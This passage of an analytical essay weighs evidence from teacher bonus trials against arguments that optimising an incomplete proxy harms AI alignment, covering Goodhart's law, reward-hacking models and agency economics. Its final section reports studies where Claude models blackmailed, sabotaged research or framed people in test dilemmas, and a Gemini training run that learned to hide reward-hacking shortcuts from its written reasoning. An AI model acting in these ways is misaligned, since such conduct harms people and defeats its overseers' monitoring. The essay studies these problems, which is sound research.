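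Dinerstein and Opper (2022), in *Screening with Multitasking*, compared untenured teachers with tenured ones and with earlier teachers at the same career stage. Counting test scores towards tenure raised teachers' effect on current scores by 0.015 to 0.033 SD, but their effect fell on outcomes that did not count, including pupils' attendance, course grades and results in later years. This is strong distortion, although the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because something else could have changed for new teachers at the same time.

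The finding also weakens an argument from the Indian results. In New York, teachers who were good at raising test scores tended to be good at improving the other outcomes too. This pattern described differences between teachers and did not predict what a given teacher would do under pressure, so it was not a sound basis for expecting a reward for test scores to improve everything. The same caution applies to the Indian regression, but not to the randomised comparison of science scores.

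A response to test-score incentives that harms current pupils can still benefit later ones. Dinerstein and Opper found that the teachers who were best at the unrewarded work raised their test results most when tenure was at stake. One reason is that these teachers normally spend more of their free time on unrewarded work, so they have more time to shift towards raising test scores. Their response helped them to get tenure, and although it changed the decision for only 4% of teachers, it raised the tenured group's average ability in unrewarded work by 7.7% of a standard deviation. Once teachers had tenure, their test results returned to their earlier level. Dinerstein and Opper estimate that the district gains overall from this response if teachers stay for between 3.5 and 45 years after tenure.

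A yearly bonus has no such benefit unless it changes who becomes or remains a teacher. The New York policy shows that, for pupils in the classroom at the time, progress on a rewarded outcome does not always improve other outcomes.

### Which conditions the evidence supports

The best-supported conditions are those that researchers varied within a single trial. The Pakistani trial changed only the measure of performance, and every main outcome was at least as good under the broader measure. In the Indian trial, individual bonuses did more for unrewarded subjects than group bonuses did. Both results come from particular school systems, but neither depends on comparing countries.

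There is also fairly good evidence that the gap between coaching and good teaching matters. Kenyan teachers faced exams that rewarded test-taking technique, and their pupils' gains largely disappeared on a different exam. Gains in the Indian trial and the Pakistani private schools extended to new or outside questions, so pupils there seem to have learned more. The trials also differed in their teachers, exams and prizes, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

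It is harder to tell whether the size of the reward matters. The Kenyan prizes were worth about 2% to 4% of a year's salary to the teachers who won them, and only about half the schools won, so the average across all teachers was below the 3% that the Indian researchers had planned for. An excessive reward therefore cannot explain why the Kenyan gains did not reflect lasting learning. The clearest harm occurred in New York, where teachers risked losing their jobs, which fits the idea that high stakes are harmful. But New York also differed from India in how teachers worked, what the tests covered and how researchers measured the effects.

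The Indian and Kenyan schemes plausibly did little damage because teachers had unused time, while New York's teachers had less of it. This explanation remains a conjecture because none of these studies offered the same bonus to schools with high and low teacher absence and then compared the unrewarded outcomes. Spillovers from reading and maths probably helped Indian pupils in science, but the role of spillovers is also a conjecture, because no trial here varied how much an unrewarded outcome depended on the rewarded skills while keeping the bonus the same.

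## What the trial does to the argument about AI and proxies

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding measurable results, and the results can go wrong in ways that resemble teaching to the test. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. A common argument generalises from cases like this:

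1. Developers train an AI on a proxy that leaves out some of the things people value.
2. Pursuing the proxy uses up resources that the omitted things need.
3. The harder the AI optimises the proxy, the more of those resources it uses.
4. The omitted things therefore get worse.

The argument concludes that distortion is strong, and its second step uses multitask theory as a reason to expect rewarded and unrewarded goals to compete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that what a designer thinks of as one task is often several. A robot that fetches coffee must also avoid hurting people in the break room. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward the car for making room for other drivers. They suggest that it may be better to reward speed less than one could. They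 claim only that the unmeasured task may suffer, which is compatible with the Indian result.

### The claim that distortion is inevitable

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* goes further and calls reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what the score was meant to reward, "a structural inevitability". In its model, an AI divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, of which the evaluation covers only some. The AI behaves as if each quality had the weight

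v = m × r + (1 − m) × w

where

- w is the quality's true value to the principal;
- r is its reward in the evaluation, which is zero if the evaluation leaves it out;
- m is the extent to which the evaluation, and not the principal's real goal, drives the AI's behaviour.

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable (w = 1 for both), the evaluation rewards only the first (r = 1), and m is 0.5. The weights are then 1 and 0.5. Suppose also that the AI has 10 units of effort and that each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it. The AI then puts 8 units into the rewarded quality and 2 into the other, while the ideal split is 5 and 5.

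The proof compares the AI's effort with this ideal, so it establishes only weak distortion. Whether the unrewarded quality gets worse depends on what the AI would have done without the reward. If it would have put only 1 unit into each quality, training doubles the effort on the unrewarded one to 2 units, which is still well short of the ideal 5. The model rules this case out because its agent always spends the whole budget and, when m is zero, spends it exactly as the principal wants. These assumptions poorly describe teachers who are often absent, or an AI before training.

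In the model, each quality also depends only on the effort put into it, so better reading could not help with science. The paper concedes that unrewarded qualities may "free-ride" on work that also serves rewarded ones. It argues that some under-investment remains unless the overlap is perfect, but that is again weak distortion.

### A theorem about omitted goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result closer to strong distortion. It describes the world as a list of attributes that people care about, and the proxy covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together.

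Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with low scores on those two and high scores on the others, and no attribute can fall below zero:

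| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because a little revenue is worth more than the diversity it costs. Past the halfway point it does harm, and the final total is lower than at the start. The theorem extends this to any fixed proxy that leaves something out. Total value eventually falls below any level one cares to name, provided that

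- every attribute draws on the same limited resources, so that lowering an omitted one always frees something for a rewarded one;
- the AI goes on optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go, or rises without limit;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains;
- pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

The first condition is the second premise of the proxy argument in mathematical form. The theorem shows what follows if goals compete in this way, but it gives no independent reason to think they do.

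Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that limited optimisation can be safe. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the AI wastes nothing, small gains in the proxy raise total value. People can repeat these gains by updating the proxy often enough. Even in this favourable case, the omitted attributes never rise, whereas they did in Andhra Pradesh, so the model does not describe the trial.

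### Which kind of Goodhart effect is crowding out?

The theorem is one version of Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguished four ways in which this can happen:

- In the regressional kind, the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest scores partly selects for the difference between them. A basketball team that recruits on height alone will get some tall players who are not very good.
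- In the extremal kind, heavy optimisation moves into a range where the usual link between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal go together for some other reason, so raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.
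- In the adversarial kind, someone deliberately games the proxy.

Multitask crowding out most resembles the causal kind. Dedicated teachers tend to get good results in both maths and science, so scores in the two subjects are correlated across classrooms, but a teacher can raise maths scores by taking time from science. Crowding out is worse than the basic causal case because the unrewarded outcome falls rather than staying the same. Test coaching and cheating are closer to the adversarial kind.

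Goodhart's law does not always imply harm either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimising a measure can be merely useless or can damage the goal, depending on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that damage is more likely when very large gaps are relatively common.

### The trial as a counterexample

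A critic could use the Andhra Pradesh trial against the proxy argument. The bonus left out science and social studies, so the proxy was incomplete, as the argument's first premise says. If pursuing a proxy always took resources from whatever it omitted, pupils in bonus schools should have done worse in those subjects, but they did better. The critic would conclude that a proxy's incompleteness is not enough to establish the argument's conclusion.

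This objection to the word "inevitably" is sound, since one counterexample refutes a universal claim. The second premise fails when the rewarded and omitted goals share causes, as science and reading plausibly do, or when the agent has effort to spare. But it can still hold in other cases, as it seems to with the New York tenure policy.

The scope of the objection depends on what an AI's proxy leaves out. A system that learns to pass programming tests may well become better at writing programs that nobody tests, because both need the same skill. It is much less obvious that passing tests requires honesty or concern for the people a program affects. These qualities may have less in common with passing tests than science has with reading.

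The trial is weak evidence about the third premise, that stronger optimisation does more harm to the omitted goals, because the bonus was only about 3% of pay and cheating was hard. Science scores rose more under individual bonuses than under group bonuses, which is the opposite of what the premise would suggest, but even the individual incentive was mild.

The teachers also had ordinary human motives. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives the example of a worker who is paid to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, because law and custom cover what the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Teaching science was likewise part of the job for teachers in Andhra Pradesh, whether or not it earned a bonus. An AI without such motives and norms might treat a goal omitted from its reward far worse than the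 teachers did.

### When pressure becomes extreme

Defenders of the proxy argument can reply that a link between two goals may survive mild pressure but break under extreme pressure. A teacher with a small bonus might raise reading scores by teaching reading, which also helps in science. If the bonus were worth ten years' salary, the teacher might earn more by getting hold of the test paper, which would do nothing for science. This would be an extremal Goodhart effect that led to an adversarial one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly warns that the patterns it found might not last once models can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models it studied were too weak to do.

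The reply is plausible, but it needs evidence of its own. Someone who cites teachers to show that rewarded and unrewarded goals compete has to accept the evidence on teachers, which is mixed. Someone who relies on extreme optimisation can fairly set the Indian trial aside, but must also give up the teacher analogy, since no teacher has ever been under that kind of pressure. The theorem does not supply the missing evidence, because it assumes that the goals compete. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) asks which models could be informative about Goodhart effects severe enough to cause human extinction, and notes that earlier work, including the theorem, did not directly address that question.

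### Does agency economics apply to AI?

There is a wider dispute about whether economic research on principals and agents is good evidence about AI at all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that machine learning will make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly than goals they cannot. For example, an AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether voting for her would bring about the society he wants. Christiano fears that, as AI becomes more powerful, proxies such as profit or the number of reported crimes will no longer reflect what people wanted them to measure, and that humans will gradually lose control.

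The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this does not fit the large literature on agency problems. Economists have found that these problems get worse when, for example, agents can hide more of what they do or results are noisier, but they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict limited losses. Hanson compares humanity to a rich child who must hire people to manage an estate, and doubts that the child would on average do worse by hiring abler managers. He puts the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

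Other researchers answered that the existing models transfer poorly to AI. The models' results tend to be sensitive to the exact assumptions, and few describe an agent that can do things its principal has never thought of. The models also cover only how much an agent can gain from a particular job, while Christiano's worst outcomes come later, when AI systems use the influence they have built up. On this view, the literature neither supports nor refutes Christiano's scenario.

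If that answer is right, the Indian trial is poor evidence that AI training will be harmless, but the multitask model is also poor evidence that it will do damage. Critics of Hanson who reject agency economics when its conclusions are reassuring cannot consistently rely on it to support their alarm.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic about the economic approach. They argue that an AI system delegating work to others faces the conditions that economists study, because it cannot see everything the others know and their goals may differ from its own. This is a good reason to use the economic concepts, but it does not show that a result about teachers will hold for AI systems, whether or not that result shows strong distortion.

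### Results from trained models

Experiments on AI systems avoid the problem of transfer, and they provide examples of both spillover and distortion. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude, the AI model made by the researchers' company, Anthropic. The tests used fictional dilemmas where Claude could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. An older version, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of cases.

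They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. These produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set. The advice-trained model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour.

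The parallel with reading and science is fairly close. Training the model on advice to users also improved its own conduct, probably because both draw on the way it reasons about ethics. But when the researchers did not rewrite the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as before training.

In the same work, training on cases like the test improved the proxy, the test score, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, much as coaching can raise exam marks without improving what pupils know. Kutasov and colleagues regard this as risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect.

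Anthropic's researchers also considered whether other parts of the training had accidentally encouraged the original misbehaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had covered conversations but hardly any tasks in which the model used tools. This looks more like neglect of an omitted goal than active damage to it. Gains from the new training also persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. However, Anthropic's reinforcement learning includes safety tasks, so this does not show what rewards for maths or programming alone would do.

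These experiments mostly trained the model to imitate good examples that the researchers chose because they might generalise. They are evidence against the idea that training on one thing must harm another, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a model maximises a flawed score.

A training run at Google is more relevant to that question. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about the effect of training a model on its written reasoning, where it may mention the shortcuts it takes to earn reward. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

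When training has access to a model's reasoning, it may reward what the model writes about shortcuts, which is only a proxy for whether it takes them. In this run the model came to mention shortcuts less often while taking them more often. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. This is strong distortion, because the pressure made the written reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour than it would otherwise have been. The quoted figures do not show whether the pressure also caused the rise in shortcuts, because they omit the rate of shortcuts in the comparison run. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

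The model satisfied the measure in a way that did not serve the goal, which is closer to test coaching than to neglect of science. It had not run out of effort for honest reasoning, and this kind of gaming can happen even when the two goals do not compete for resources. An argument for AI risk that relies on such gaming does not need the second premise, so the science results from Andhra Pradesh do little to weaken it.

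Reward-based training may also matter less for some traits than the proxy argument suggests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models came from earlier stages, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and then from examples. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use such measurements to test whether rewarding one outcome crowds out another in a given model, instead of relying on an analogy with teachers.
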